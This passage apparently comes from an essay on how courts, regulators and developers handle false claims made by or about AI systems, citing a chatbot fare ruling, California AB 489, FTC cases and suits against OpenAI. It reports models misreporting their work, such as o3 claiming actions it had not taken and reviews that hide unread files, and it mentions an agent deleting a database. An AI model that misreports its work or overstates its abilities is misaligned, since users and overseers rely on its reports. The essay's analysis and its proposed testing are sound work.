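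The chatbot's statement was about the airline's fares, not about itself, but the tribunal's reasoning could extend to a self-report. If a company sold the power link and its controller told a customer it was safe to remove a cable, the company might struggle to argue that only the controller was responsible. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a simple fact that the airline could easily have checked. A forecast about 20 metres would raise harder questions, such as whether the customer should have tested the link first.

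California prohibits AI chatbots from using terms that falsely imply that a licensed person is giving their health advice. Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's existing bans on falsely claiming a health-care licence to companies that develop or deploy AI. It covers both a system's advertising and its functionality. The boards that license health professionals can act against violations, and each prohibited use counts as a separate violation.

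This rule is easier to apply than a general ban on overconfidence. No language model holds a nursing licence, so a claim to hold one is always false, and a developer can search for such claims before release. A board can also act before a patient is harmed. But a system could comply fully and still give bad advice with great confidence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit that alleges ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment. As described there, the complaint concerns the advice, which a chatbot can give without claiming a licence.

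Most enforcement against exaggerated claims about AI has concerned companies' advertising. DoNotPay promoted its service as a "robot lawyer", but the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company hadn't tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. In September 2024, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The commission also acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. In a test on general text, the tool was right only 53% of the time.

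An advertisement is easier to regulate than a chatbot's answer because the company writes it once and can check it before publishing. A model may phrase a claim about its abilities differently in each of a million conversations, and the company may see none of them. The difference may hardly matter to customers, who are misled in much the same way whether they read a false claim of "98% accurate" on a website or hear it from the tool itself.

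In the newest cases against OpenAI, eight state attorneys general each sued the company on 14 October 2026 (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They allege that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. The suits concern the company's promises about ChatGPT, not ChatGPT's statements about what it can do.

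OpenAI disputes that product law applies to chatbots. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that the company asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT can't be considered a product. If judges in California accepted a similar argument, Brooks and the other plaintiffs would lose an important part of their case. The attorneys general might be less affected, since consumer laws against misleading marketing usually cover services as well as products.

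### Which responses can prevent the next false claim

A correction comes too late for anyone who has already relied on the claim. Sakana's claim was corrected quickly and probably did little harm to anyone but the company, because other programmers could run the kernels themselves. Brooks had to discover his error alone, after he had signed warnings sent across North America.

Liability also comes only after harm has occurred, although the prospect of it can change a company's behavior beforehand, depending on how much money is at stake and how many customers complain. At about C$800 a case, an airline might find it cheaper to pay the few customers who complain than to correct its chatbot. Twelve product liability suits give OpenAI a stronger incentive, but nobody can yet separate their effect on its products from the effects of bad publicity or ordinary improvements in training.

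Redesigning a system can prevent harm even when the model's statements stay as unreliable as before. An agent with no access to the live database can't delete it, however confident it is. The engineer can apply the same idea to the power link by keeping the old cable connected until an independent meter shows that the receiver gets enough power, so that the sensor keeps running if the controller is wrong.

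The most direct evidence on reducing the false claims themselves comes from training experiments, in which researchers reward models for accurate confidence or honest confessions and then measure the result. Evidence from commercial products is less conclusive. OpenAI changed its training after o3 claimed actions it hadn't taken, but Smyth and colleagues tested only later models, so we can't tell from their file reviews whether the change helped.

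A fair comparison would give the old and new versions of a model the same tasks and check their reports against the same kind of log. The comparison needn't be large. If 80% of a model's incomplete reviews were misleading and a change in training cut this to 60%, about 80 incomplete reviews from each version would be enough to detect the difference roughly four times in five. Developers already have the older versions and could run this test before each release. They should also count how often the new version finishes the work, because a model that reports every gap but leaves twice as many files unread may be no more useful to the person who asked for the review.
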